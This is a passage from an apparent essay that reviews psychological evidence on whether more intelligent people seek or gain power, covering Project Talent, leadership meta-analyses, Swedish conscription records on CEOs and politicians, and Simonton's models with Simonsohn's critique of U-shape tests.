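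Major suggested that some of the less able students may have misunderstood words such as "influential", or overestimated how much others looked up to them. The adjustment may also remove too much. A student who does well at everything has good reason to describe herself favorably, and subtracting the general tendency to do so removes accurate self-description along with flattery. In a separate sample of 219 college students, the adjustment lowered the average correlation between Project Talent's scales and the matching scales of a standard questionnaire from 0.56 to 0.36. Major attributed the drop to a bias that both questionnaires shared.

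In most grades, then, the straight-line trend between ability and leadership is positive or negative depending on a statistical adjustment that reasonable researchers could make or omit. That is a good reason not to conclude much from a correlation of 0.09. The upward bend is more reliable, since it appears with and without the adjustment, but it is small. *Linear and nonlinear associations between general intelligence and personality in Project TALENT* (2014), the published version of this research, reports that the bend accounts for about 2 percent of the differences in leadership among boys, using the adjusted scores.

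Using the same method, Major did find a clear drop in sociability among the brightest students. Tenth-grade girls two standard deviations above average in ability scored 0.70 standard deviations lower on sociability than girls of average ability. If the brightest students had reported a similar drop in leadership, Major would almost certainly have seen it. The popular impression that brilliant people don't want power may come partly from mistaking their lower sociability for a lack of interest in power.

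Studies of gifted people are of limited use here because they usually measure extraversion as a whole, which includes both sociability and dominance. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* compares members of the high-IQ society Mensa with the general population. It reports that only two of the five broad personality traits, openness and neuroticism (the tendency to feel negative emotions), have reproducible links to giftedness. Major describes a study of Israeli adolescents who scored in the top 1 to 3 percent on an intelligence test and did not differ significantly from other adolescents in extraversion. If very bright people are less sociable and slightly more dominant, a test of extraversion could show no difference.

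Project Talent is limited evidence on ambition. Its participants were American teenagers in 1960, and most of the people they could have led were their classmates. Its leadership scale covers perceived influence, which has the problems described above. Even so, if LeCun were right that the smartest people do not want to dominate, leadership scores should fall at the top of the ability range. They rise there in Project Talent, the largest dataset that could have shown a fall.

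### Willingness to lead, and stories about power

Questionnaires on the motivation to lead are closer to actual decisions about taking a post. In *Toward a theory of individual differences and leadership*, Chan and Drasgow (2001) introduced the idea and found three kinds of motivation in samples from different occupations and cultures. People with affective-identity motivation like leading and think of themselves as leaders. People with social-normative motivation feel a duty to lead when asked. People with noncalculative motivation will take on a leadership role without first weighing what they stand to gain or lose.

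Chan and Drasgow found that these motives improved predictions of leadership potential even after controlling for general mental ability. This suggests that the motivation to lead is at least partly distinct from intelligence. But two measures can each improve a prediction whether they are unrelated or moderately related, so we can't tell from this finding whether more intelligent people are more willing to lead.

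*Motivation to lead*, a meta-analysis of 100 studies by Badura, Grijalva and colleagues (2020), found that three kinds of motivation to lead were only modestly related to one another. Each had its own pattern of links with personality, ability and experience. This is a reason to look at each kind separately, since a total score could hide a positive link between ability and one kind and a negative link between ability and another. The three motives also partly explained how more distant influences affect leadership. Because those influences included gender, personality, past leadership experience and confidence in one's ability to lead, as well as general mental ability, the overall result does not show that ability itself makes people keener to lead.

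Someone who wants power only as a means would probably score low on noncalculative motivation. The mother who runs for the school board to get a crossing built, for example, knows what she stands to gain. If more intelligent people weigh the costs and benefits of a post more carefully, they could score lower on this scale and still seek power whenever it served their goals.

The results for dominance also can't substitute for results on the implicit power motive, which researchers score from stories about pictures, because story scores and questionnaire scores are nearly unrelated. Stanek and Ones included only self-report questionnaires. Story length can also create a false link between power scores and intelligence, which may be sizable. If verbal ability correlated 0.30 with the number of words people write but was unrelated to the desire for power, and length affected power scores as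 much as it did among the Michigan students, the unadjusted scores would still correlate with verbal ability at about 0.45 × 0.30, or 0.14, only because students with higher verbal ability wrote more. That is larger than the whole correlation between ability and dominance.

Adjusting for length removes this false link, but it could also remove part of a real one. A student who cares about power may write more because the pictures interest her. The best evidence would come from a study that reports the correlation with and without the adjustment and includes a nonverbal reasoning test.

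Stanek and Ones also excluded attitudes and values, including social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. This orientation would be a poor measure of personal ambition anyway, because a person can approve of a strict hierarchy and be content with a low place in it.

### What a correlation of 0.10 looks like

Excluding Project Talent, the corrected correlation between ability and dominance is about 0.10. By the convention Stanek and Ones follow, a correlation of this size is small but may have consequences in the long run. It is too small to notice in daily life. A researcher would need about 780 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

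If ability and dominance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.10, we would expect people with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, to be 0.2 standard deviations above average in dominance (0.10 × 2). They would still vary in dominance almost as much as the whole population does. About 58 percent of them would be more dominant than average, compared with 50 percent of people of average ability, and about 14 percent would be among the most dominant tenth of the population.

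Even if brighter people are slightly more dominant on average, few of the most dominant people are very bright. In a town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 are in the most dominant tenth and 100 are in the top 1 percent for ability. If the two traits were unrelated, about 10 people would be in both groups. With a correlation of 0.10, about 15 would be, and the other 985 or so of the most dominant people would be outside the top 1 percent for ability.

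The same calculation for other correlations shows how little we can learn from noticing that dominant people are seldom brilliant.

| Correlation between ability and dominance | Chance that someone with an IQ of 130 is more dominant than average | Chance that this person is in the most dominant tenth | Share of the most dominant tenth who are in the top 1 percent for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.10 | 42% | 7% | 0.6% |
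| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 58% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 24% | 3.1% |
| 0.50 | 88% | 37% | 5.2% |

The last column shows that LeCun and Zador's remark that power-seekers are rarely the smartest would be true in every row, even the one with a correlation of 0.50, which would be a remarkably strong link between ability and a personality trait. To support a negative link, they would have to show that the smartest are rarer among power-seekers than in the whole population. In the town of 10,000, they would have to find about 6 of the smartest among the 1,000 most dominant people, instead of 10 or 15. Nobody could make that comparison from memory by thinking of a few dozen politicians.

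The calculation assumes that the link is the same at every level of ability. If leadership really does rise faster among the brightest, as in Project Talent, the overlap at the top would be somewhat larger than 15. It would also be larger if personality varied more among very intelligent people than among others, as Major notes some studies have found. More of the very intelligent would then be extremely dominant and more would be extremely submissive, even if their average were the same as everyone else's.

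## Do more intelligent people more often end up in charge?

More intelligent people end up in charge more often, but their advantage is modest. In the best-known meta-analysis, the corrected correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, about twice the figure for intelligence and dominance. Swedish military records, which cover nearly every man of a generation, show that company heads and politicians are well above average in intelligence but below doctors, who seldom run large organisations.

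### Estimates from 1948 to 2004

For decades, textbooks taught that traits such as intelligence had little to do with leadership. They relied on two reviews, by Ralph Stogdill (1948) and Richard Mann (1959). Antonakis (2009), in *Predictors of leadership*, argues that readers misinterpreted both. Stogdill and Mann found traits associated with leadership, but the results conflicted between studies, and they had no good method for combining them. Baczyńska and Rowiński (2015), in *A trait profile of top and middle managers*, mention that even Stogdill's review, which is often cited as evidence against the importance of traits, did not rule out that individual differences could predict how effective a leader is.

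Small studies would have conflicted even if intelligence always gave the same advantage. If the true correlation were 0.25 and every study tested 40 people, about a third of the studies would by chance find a correlation below 0.10 or above 0.40, and only about a third would reach statistical significance. A reviewer who counted significant results would conclude that intelligence usually didn't matter.

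Textbook writers also took Mann's findings as evidence about how well leaders perform. His title included the word "performance", but his studies measured leader emergence, meaning whom group members or observers rated or nominated as leader.

Zaccaro (2007) describes two lines of work that reopened the question in the 1980s. David Kenny and Zaccaro reanalysed an experiment that kept changing both the tasks and the members of each group. They found that between 49 and 82 percent of the variation in who emerged as leader was associated with the person. If leadership depended mainly on the situation, different people should have emerged each time. The reanalysis didn't identify which trait was responsible. Separately, Robert Lord, Christy De Vader and George Alliger pooled Mann's studies in a 1986 meta-analysis, and Antonakis gives their correlation between intelligence and leadership emergence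 as 0.50.

The current estimate is much lower. In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) pooled 151 independent samples from 96 sources. They found an average correlation of 0.21 after correcting for unreliable measurement, and 0.27 after also correcting for range restriction. Two measures with a correlation of 0.50 share 25 percent of their variation, compared with 7 percent at 0.27 and 4 percent at 0.21. Part of the drop may be because the 1986 analysis covered only leadership emergence, while the later one also included effectiveness.

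None of these figures separates intelligence from other traits. As DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) pointed out, the leading meta-analyses studied gender, personality or intelligence one at a time, without controlling for the others. If more intelligent people are also more self-confident, and groups follow confident people, then some of the 0.21 correlation is due to confidence.

### Looking clever and being clever

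Some of the studies behind the 0.21 correlation used written intelligence tests, while others asked people how intelligent they thought someone was. Judge and colleagues found that perceived intelligence correlated more strongly with leadership.

The result could mean that people rate someone as intelligent because they have seen her lead, or that they choose her as leader because she seems intelligent, since they can't see anyone's test score. Judge and colleagues took it as support for implicit leadership theory, which holds that people have an idea of what a typical leader is like and treat whoever fits it as a leader. Intelligence is part of that idea. But an engineer who realises that a plan will fail and explains it haltingly may be the most intelligent person in the meeting and still fit the idea less well than a colleague who answers every question quickly.

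Antonakis draws the same distinction for traits in general. A trait can help someone lead because it improves their work or because other people believe it does. His most striking evidence for the second is a 2005 study by Alexander Todorov and colleagues. They showed adults photographs of the winner and runner-up in American congressional elections, neither of whom the participants recognised, and asked which looked more competent. The candidate they chose had won in about 70 percent of races, and seeing the photographs for one second was enough. In a later experiment, children asked to choose a boat's captain from candidates' photographs picked the election winner about as often. Nobody can judge a politician's ability that accurately from a photograph, so much of what makes someone look competent must be unrelated to their ability.

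Antonakis reports that Judge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between written intelligence tests and objective measures of leaders' effectiveness, such as a group's results, but much lower correlations with leadership emergence and with ratings of effectiveness. Their summary states that intelligence correlated equally well with objective and perceptual measures of leadership, but it combines test scores with other people's ratings of intelligence. Studies in which people rate both a person's intelligence and her leadership probably raise the perceptual average, because a good impression lifts both ratings.

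So tested ability seems to help leaders get results more than it helps them get noticed. Antonakis remarks that smart people apparently don't impress observers very much, and some researchers think groups even rate a leader lower for being much brighter than they are. The link between ability and results may also depend on stress. Judge and colleagues found that intelligence predicted leadership when the leader was under little stress but not when stress was high. Antonakis objects that they left out 13 relevant samples, most of which showed that ability helped under high stress too, if anything more than under low stress.

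He also argues that American voters don't choose presidents for their intelligence. Across presidents, estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with rated greatness. If voters had picked only very bright candidates, he reasons, presidents would hardly differ in intelligence and the correlation would be close to zero. But presidents could differ a good deal in intelligence and still all be brighter than most voters. Also, presidents such as Lincoln never took an IQ test, and anyone who estimates their intelligence from biographies already knows how their presidencies turned out, so the estimates are again of perceived intelligence.

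### What the correction for range restriction assumes

The step from 0.21 to 0.27 depends on how much less the people in these studies differed in ability than the whole population does. The standard formula is:

R = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people studied, R is the correlation expected in the population, and U is the population's standard deviation in ability divided by that of the people studied. We can put in the two published figures and solve for U:

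U = (R / r) × √((1 − r²) / (1 − R²)) = (0.27 / 0.21) × √(0.956 / 0.927) = 1.286 × 1.015 = 1.31

The population's spread was therefore about 1.3 times that of the samples, though the ratio could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.37 because both correlations are rounded. If the population's standard deviation is 15 IQ points, the samples' was about 11.5. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth of a bell curve would shrink its spread by about this much, and that degree of selection is plausible for university students or officers.

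Psychologists who study hiring now disagree about whether researchers should make such corrections. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that their field, including their own earlier work, had corrected far too much. They note that if a company hires the top half of applicants on an ability test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60 percent of the spread among all applicants. But most studies test people already in the job, whom the company chose by some other method, such as an interview. Interviews and other common methods correlate at 0.50 or less with ability, so choosing people that way leaves at least 90 percent of the spread in ability, unless the company takes only a tiny share of applicants.

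The table applies their figures to the leadership correlation.

| How the people came to be in the study | Spread of their IQs (standard deviation) | U | 0.21 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Selection by a method that correlates 0.50 with ability | 13.5 or more | 1.11 or less | 0.23 or less |
| Selection implied by the published 0.27 | 11.5 | 1.31 | 0.27 |
| Selection of the top half on an ability test | 9 | 1.67 | 0.34 |

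Meta-analysts have often calculated U from the few studies that tested applicants and applied it to all the others. In one European analysis of ability and job performance, this correction and the one for unreliable ratings raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees. Sackett and colleagues recommend no correction when the amount of restriction is unknown, because they consider a small underestimate better than a large overestimate. Their critics reply that employees often vary only about 70 percent as much in ability as the comparison group does, so leaving out the correction seriously underestimates the correlation.

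Judge and colleagues used the norms in test manuals to estimate the spread of scores in the population. Sackett and colleagues advise care with this method, because an employer needs to know the spread among applicants for a particular job. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, found that national norms now exaggerate the spread among applicants. Applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability as education has become more widespread, and in about 75 percent of cases the appropriate correction for range restriction is minimal.

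But the whole population is the right comparison when the question is who ends up in charge. An employer can ignore people who never apply, but we need to include them to find out whether ability leads to power. National norms are therefore less of a problem here than in hiring. The more serious objection is that one average ratio can't suit students, managers and army recruits alike.

The dispute makes little difference for leadership. With a correlation of 0.21, about 57 in 100 people of above-average ability would also be above average in leadership, compared with about 59 if the correlation were 0.27. The dispute matters more for job performance, where Sackett and colleagues lowered many estimates by 0.10 to 0.20.

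### Supervisors, chief executives and politicians

Researchers can avoid range restriction by testing nearly everyone and waiting to see who gets power. Daly and colleagues analysed two British cohorts that come close to this. The children took tests of verbal skill, reasoning and general ability at age 10 or 11, according to Business Insider's *Kids with this characteristic are more likely to become future leaders*. On average, each additional standard deviation of ability raised the chance of later supervising others by 6.2 percentage points.

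In the first cohort, 37.3 percent of children one standard deviation above average later held supervisory posts, compared with 25.4 percent of those one standard deviation below. In the second, the figures were 27.8 and 15.1 percent. If the chance of getting such a post depends on an underlying tendency that follows a bell curve, these gaps correspond to correlations of about 0.17 and 0.22, close to the 0.21 from the meta-analysis. More intelligent children also tended to supervise more people as adults, although most of them supervised nobody.

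The best evidence on positions of greater power comes from Sweden, where military service was compulsory and almost every young man took the same two-day examination at about 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) matched the scores of 1.3 million men with company registers for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of them had run a company. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) did the same for candidates in national and municipal elections.

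| Group of Swedish men | Cognitive ability compared with all Swedish men | Rough IQ equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of small companies | Average 0.5 standard deviations higher | 108 |
| Mayors | Average 0.68 standard deviations higher | 110 |
| Members of parliament | Average 0.84 standard deviations higher | 113 |
| Heads of large companies | Median higher than 83 percent of men | 114 |

Ability rises steadily with the size of the company, from small ones with less than about 13 million dollars in assets to large ones with more than 1.3 billion. In politics, it rises from people who ran for a council and lost, to council members, to mayors, to members of parliament. The last step is the one comparison in which the people with less power scored higher. Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Mayors run schools, child care and care for the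 elderly, and municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

An average IQ 10 to 14 points above the mean is consistent with a correlation near 0.2, because even a weak link shows up clearly among the people who get very scarce posts. The figures from Adams and colleagues imply that about 145 of the 1.3 million men, or 1 in 9,000, headed large companies. If these were the men with the strongest overall tendency to reach such a post, they would average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean on that tendency. If that tendency correlated at 0.21 with ability, they would average 0.21 × 3.9, or about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in ability, which is an IQ of 112.

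LeCun told TIME that the smartest are not the chiefs, and in Sweden that is true. Dal Bó and colleagues found that lawyers and academic social scientists scored higher on intelligence than both mayors and company heads, and that doctors scored highest. But the average member of parliament scored higher than about 80 percent of Swedish men.

Very able people are still over-represented in top jobs. Adams and colleagues found that 17 percent of the heads of large companies were in the top 4 percent for ability, about four times as many as we would expect if ability made no difference. But that is only about 25 men out of some 52,000 with scores that high, so roughly 1 in 2,000 of these men ran a large company, compared with 1 in 9,000 of all men.

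American estimates are much higher. Jonathan Wai calculated in 2013 that 38.6 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives had attended a college whose required test scores probably put them in the top 1 percent of ability. Fortune 500 companies are larger than most Swedish ones, which may account for some of the difference. But Wai had no test scores for the executives themselves, so he inferred their ability from the college they attended. Colleges with very high average scores also admit some students for other reasons, and the contacts and famous name their graduates gain may also help them become chief executives.

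The Swedish records contain test scores only for men. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025), the newest study of this kind, has the same limit. It used the tests that the Finnish army gives its conscripts. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' summary, both local and national politicians scored above the general population in cognitive ability and in other traits, such as motivation and honesty. The Swedish pattern is therefore not unique to Sweden, though Finland is a very similar country.

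Research conflicts on whether the link between intelligence and earnings fades at the very top. Hedrih (2023), in *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*, describes a Swedish study in which the highest earners had similar ability regardless of their exact income. Terviö, in *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, found that average ability in Finland rose ever more steeply near the top. In any case, income is a poor measure of power, since a surgeon may earn more than a mayor but have less power.

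### Why ability and office go together

The British children took the tests at 10 or 11 and the Swedish recruits mostly at 18, before any of them had held a leadership job, so the demands of such a job can't have sharpened their thinking and raised their scores.

Family background is a more serious alternative explanation, since well-off parents might give their children both higher test scores and an easier route to office. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings, who grew up in the same home. The politicians scored higher, and their lead over their siblings was 70 percent of their lead over the population. If politicians were 10 IQ points above average, their brothers would be about 3 points above. Even the brothers' higher scores aren't clear evidence of privilege, because brothers resemble each other in ability. The fathers of council members also had incomes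 spread almost evenly across the Swedish income distribution.

In business, by contrast, the men who ran large companies had fathers with much higher incomes than average. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower in ability than the chief executives of companies outside family control. People who start or inherit a company can gain power without being compared with other candidates.

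More intelligent people probably end up in charge partly because they get more education. In the British cohorts, education partially explained the link between childhood ability and supervising others. Steel and Fariborzi argue that employers use degrees as a substitute for measuring ability. If so, employers may recognize more intelligent applicants mainly by their degrees.

This also affects how to read studies that find no effect of ability. *Intelligence, personality, and management level* (2024) reports on more than 50,000 working adults. Senior executives scored highest, especially on word meaning and number speed, but in a subsample of 2,368, ability explained less than 1 percent of the differences in rank beyond what personality explained. *Predicting Leadership Status Through Trait Emotional Intelligence and Cognitive Ability* used the same ability test and found that none of its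 five parts predicted who was a leader. It suggests that trait emotional intelligence, which is how people rate their own emotional skills, accounts for the effect. But the analysis also held education constant. If ability gets people degrees and degrees get them promoted, comparing only people with the same education leaves out that effect of ability.

More intelligent people may end up in charge because they perform better, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Being Smart Is Not Enough* (Bergner, 2020) found that among 123 business leaders, the more intelligent ones were more likely to have reached the top level, but their supervisors rated their work only slightly higher. In Sweden, Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' cognitive ability, personality as rated by a psychologist, and height explained little of how their companies behaved or performed, and only about a tenth of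 the extra pay that heads of large companies receive. Intelligence may still help people do well in the junior jobs from which companies promote, but a study of chief executives wouldn't detect this.

The traits selectors look for seem to matter more than intelligence. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to becoming a chief executive, and gave the psychologist's rating a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. The psychologists interviewed recruits and rated them higher if they were outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. They also had the recruits' test results, so some of the 58 percent may reflect ability. By these weights, an extra 10 centimetres of height helped a man's chances as much as an extra 9.1 IQ points, and it is hard to see how height helps someone run a company except through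 the impression it makes.

In Sweden, party members have more say than voters in which politicians get elected. Parties rank their candidates before an election, and only a handful of lower-ranked candidates have ever overtaken those above them through personal votes. The people who draw up the lists have often worked with the candidates for years, so they have a better chance than voters of telling who is able from who only seems so. The steady rise in scores from losing candidates to members of parliament suggests that they do notice ability. Scores might rise less in a country where voters choose individuals from posters and television.

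Even so, about 18,000 Swedish men in corporate management had a better combination of the three traits than the typical head of a large company but did not become head of one during the seven years of the study. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the smartest people may not want the job because of its pressure and uncertainty. That may explain why some of the smartest became doctors, but these 18,000 men had already chosen management. There were more than a hundred of them for every large company, so most could not have become head of one.

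## Can a leader be too intelligent for the group?

A group may prefer a leader who is somewhat brighter than its members to one who is much brighter. That would help explain why Judge and colleagues found that intelligence tests predict a leader's results better than they predict how others see the leader. In a 2017 study of middle managers, colleagues' ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The study gives fair evidence that extra intelligence stops improving ratings at some point. The evidence that ratings then fall is weaker, because few managers scored that high and the researchers fitted a type of curve that nearly always falls somewhere.

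### Simonton's four models

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton worked out the theory in 1985. He asked how much influence a person would have over a group at each level of intelligence, and built four models, each adding an assumption to the one before. *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalog of Simonton's papers, gives the main predictions. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the reasoning and reports the study of managers.

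The first model, intellectual superiority, assumes that people accept influence from anyone who solves problems better than they do. Influence then depends on the share of the group that a person outscores. A person with an IQ of 100 outscores 50 percent of the population, and a person with an IQ of 116 outscores 84 percent (Simonton used a standard deviation of 16). The next 16 IQ points add only 14 percentage points, because few people are left to overtake. In this model, extra intelligence beyond an IQ of about 120 adds almost no influence but never reduces it.

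In the second model, people also have to understand the leader. Simonton assumed that they can understand someone up to about one standard deviation, or 16 IQ points, above them, so a leader with an IQ of 130 would lose everyone below 114. The leader's potential followers are the people within 16 points below the leader. That range contains the most people when it is centered on the average, from 92 to 108, so the best IQ for a leader is 108. Even then, only 38 percent of people fall within it.

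Antonakis and colleagues argue that speaking plainly may not solve this problem for a very intelligent leader, because a simplified message may sound condescending to less able listeners and unsophisticated to the others. They concede that if leaders could simplify without putting anyone off, comprehension would stop mattering and the first model would apply. Their assumption that leaders can't do this is open to doubt, since good doctors do it routinely.

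The third model adds critics, because anyone brighter than the leader may find fault with the leader's ideas. Simonton subtracted the share of critics from the share of followers. The table shows the calculation for a group with an average IQ of 100.

| Leader's IQ | Share the leader outscores (first model) | Less able, but can follow (second model) | More able, so may criticize | Followers minus critics (third model) |
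|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 50% | -16 |
| 108 | 69% | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 116 | 84% | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 119 | 88% | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 97% | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| 140 | 99% | 6% | 1% | 5 |

To find the exact peak, let z be the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and let Φ(z) be the share of the group that scores below z. Followers lie between z − 1 and z, and critics lie above z:

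influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)] = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1

Now raise z slightly. Each person the leader overtakes counts twice, because the leader loses a critic and gains a follower. At the lower edge of the band, some followers can no longer keep up. The gains and losses balance when twice the height of the bell curve at z equals its height at z − 1. The height is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so:

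2e^(−z²/2) = e^(−(z − 1)²/2)

ln 2 − z²/2 = −z²/2 + z − 1/2

z = 1/2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19

The best leader is therefore about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, which is an IQ of 119 on Simonton's scale.

The limit of one standard deviation on comprehension, which looks arbitrary, hardly affects the answer. If people could follow someone 1.5 standard deviations above them, the peak would move only from 1.19 to 1.21. The weight given to criticism matters far more. If critics have no weight, the peak is at 0.5 standard deviations, as in the second model. If each critic cancels out two followers, the peak is at 1/2 + ln 3, or about 1.6, which is an IQ of 126. Simonton had no measurement to justify setting this weight at one.

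The fourth model allows for groups that differ in average ability, such as a juvenile gang and a national parliament. The best IQ for a leader rises with the group's average, so a person who is too intelligent for one group could suit another. A group averaging 110, for example, would do best with a leader at about 129. The ideal gap between leader and group is between 8 and 20 points, depending on the version of the model. It should be smaller where people mainly want support from their leader and larger where they mainly want a difficult task done.

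### The study of 379 managers

Antonakis and colleagues collected data on 379 middle managers over six years. Most worked for seven multinational companies in industries such as insurance, food and banking, and the rest were taking an executive course. The managers' average age was 38, about a quarter were women, and more than a third came from Switzerland. The companies' human resources offices named about 12 colleagues for each manager, mostly subordinates but also some peers and the manager's boss, so that managers couldn't pick their friends. In all, 2,905 colleagues filled in anonymous questionnaires, an average of nearly eight per manager.

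The questionnaires covered 13 styles of leadership. People associate ten of them with good leaders. These include inspiring others, paying attention to individuals, working out a strategy and helping people reach their goals. People associate the other three with poor leaders. One of these is laissez-faire leadership, in which the manager hardly leads at all. Colleagues of the same manager often disagreed, and only about 16 percent of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between managers. Averaging several colleagues' ratings raises the reliability to about 0.6.

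The managers took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute test of general intelligence. Because of limited time and logistics, the researchers gave it at only 8 of the 16 data collections, so they had scores for only 171 managers. The managers without scores did not differ noticeably from the others in personality, age or sex. The average score corresponds to an IQ of 111, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Everyone took the test in English, which may have lowered some Swiss or Greek managers' scores for reasons unrelated to their reasoning ability. The researchers controlled for country, but that removes only the average disadvantage of each country's managers.

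The researchers did not test the subordinates' IQs. They assumed an average of 106, based on the test publisher's figures for office workers, and added 18 points (1.2 standard deviations of 15 points each) to predict a peak at 124. Without scores for each manager's group, they could not check whether the best IQ rises with the group's average, which is the central claim of the fourth model. EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?* reports Antonakis's view that no single IQ is ideal for all managers because the ideal depends on the team. That view follows from the theory, but this study didn't test it.

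To test for a curve, the researchers fitted an equation with a linear and a squared term for intelligence to the ratings for each style, as Major did with the leadership scores in Project Talent. They controlled for sex, age, five personality traits, company, country and year. The squared term was negative for all ten good styles, as an inverted U requires. It was significant at the usual .05 level for seven of them, meaning that a bend this large would appear less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real one. For an eighth, inspirational motivation, it was significant only at the looser .10 level. The peaks for these eight styles ranged from an IQ of 117 to 122 and averaged 120.

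Across all 13 styles, the linear term for intelligence explained only 0.54 percent of the differences in ratings beyond what personality, sex and age explained. The squared term explained another 3.43 percent. A researcher who tested only for a linear relationship would have concluded that intelligence hardly mattered.

The researchers also predicted that managers with very low or very high scores would get the worst ratings on the three bad styles, but they found no significant curve for any of the three. Fradera (2017) concludes in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, published in the British Psychological Society's digest, that very intelligent leaders were struggling to use good habits rather than falling into bad ones. But nobody observed the managers independently, so a simpler reading is that their colleagues reported fewer good habits.

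The observed peak was 120, 4 points below the predicted 124, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that they may have overestimated the subordinates' IQs, or that these managers' jobs called for more emotional support than they had assumed. The prediction may also have been too high because office workers probably vary less in ability than the whole population. If their standard deviation were 12 points instead of 15, and they could still follow someone 15 points above them, Simonton's formula would put the peak at 120. The observed peak therefore gives the theory only modest support, since the theory can predict 120 or 124 depending on details that were not measured.

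### How steep is the fall?

The article gives two different values for the average slope at an IQ of 128, first -0.37 and then -0.61. The slope is the change in rating, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of intelligence. The article's table of slopes settles the matter, because it lists -0.37 at an IQ of 124 and -0.61 at 128:

| Manager's IQ | Average slope for the eight styles | Significance |
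|---|---|---|
| 106 | 0.55 | Below .01 |
| 111 (the average manager) | 0.33 | Below .05 |
| 124 | -0.37 | Below .10 |
| 128 | -0.61 | Below .05 |

Even the slope of -0.61 may be too steep. In an equation with a squared term, the slope changes at a constant rate, so the slopes in the table would reach zero, which marks the peak, at an IQ of about 117. But the average peak in the same table is 120. If that peak and the slope for the average manager are both right, the slope at the highest score in the table should be about -0.34, which is still a decline but little more than half as steep.

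The curve doesn't imply that very intelligent managers were bad at their jobs, or even that their colleagues thought so. A parabola is symmetrical, so with a peak at 120, a manager with an IQ of 130 has the same predicted rating as one with an IQ of 110, which is about average for this group. Managers with IQs of 140 and 100 also have the same predicted rating. But this symmetry comes from the equation, and the fitted curve would have been symmetrical whatever the data.

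The study also had few managers at the high end. About 38 of the 171 managers were above the peak if the scores followed a bell curve. Only about ten scored above 35 on the Wonderlic, which the article treats as an IQ of 128, although its conversion rule gives 130. For individual styles, the slope at that score was negative in all eight cases but significant at the .05 level in only three.

### Why a significant bend doesn't prove a fall

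A parabola that bends downward must eventually fall, even if the data never do. Suppose managers' ratings rose steadily up to an IQ of 102 and then stayed level. A parabola fitted to IQ scores spread like those of these managers would peak at about 120 and then fall, even though no group of managers had lower ratings than a less intelligent group. With enough managers, the squared term would be highly significant.

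The behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn has made this criticism of social science in general. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017), a post on the blog Data Colada, showed that under realistic conditions the usual method can find a U-shape 100 percent of the time when there is none. One of his examples is a logarithm, which rises ever more slowly but never falls. The method can also miss a real U-shape, however large the sample.

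Testing the slope at a high score, as Antonakis and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. They calculated the slope at 128 from a parabola fitted to all 171 managers, so it depends heavily on the many managers with average scores. Simonsohn notes that refined tests of this kind are valid only if the true relation is a parabola, and researchers rarely have reason to think it is.

His alternative is to fit two straight lines, one to people with low scores and one to people with high scores. For an inverted U, the first line must rise, the second must fall, and each slope must be significant on its own. The lines need not meet, because each only estimates the average slope in its part of the range.

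The hard part is choosing where to divide the sample. Of the choices Simonsohn compared, dividing it at the parabola's peak was the least effective. His "Robin Hood" procedure, as the software package *twolines* now implements it, starts from a flexible curve and then moves the dividing point to give the weaker line more of the data. After a reader found a case in which the test gave false positives about 20 percent of the time, Simonsohn changed it to allow for ratings that are noisier in one part of the range than in another.

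When Simonsohn applied the test to two published psychological studies that had reported U-shapes, the supposed reversal at high scores was not close to significant in either. Data from a third team passed, so the test doesn't reject every curve. Antonakis and colleagues could not have used it, because their article was already in press in March 2017 and Simonsohn published his post that September. Their sample had about 38 managers above the peak, so the test would probably have missed a real fall of the reported size anyway.

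The managers' data do favor a real fall over a levelling off. If ratings rose and then stayed level, they should still show an overall upward trend. In the invented example with a plateau at 102, the straight-line term would explain slightly more of the differences in ratings than the squared term, which captures the bend. Among the actual managers, the straight-line term explained only about a sixth as much as the squared term. Ratings that rise and then fall would more naturally produce that result, but estimates from 171 people are too imprecise to rule out a plateau.

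### The researchers' own checks

Antonakis and colleagues knew that a curve in a small sample might be a fluke, and they tried several ways of making it disappear:

- They left out the controls for company, country and year. The bend was then significant at the .05 level for eight of the ten good styles.
- They gave more weight to managers whom more colleagues had rated. The bend remained significant for six of the nine styles they report for this check.
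- They combined the related styles into two overall scores. Both scores showed a significant bend, with peaks at IQs of 121 and 118.
- They looked for unusual managers who might have produced the curve by themselves. One method flagged a single possible outlier, and removing that person made the bend stronger.
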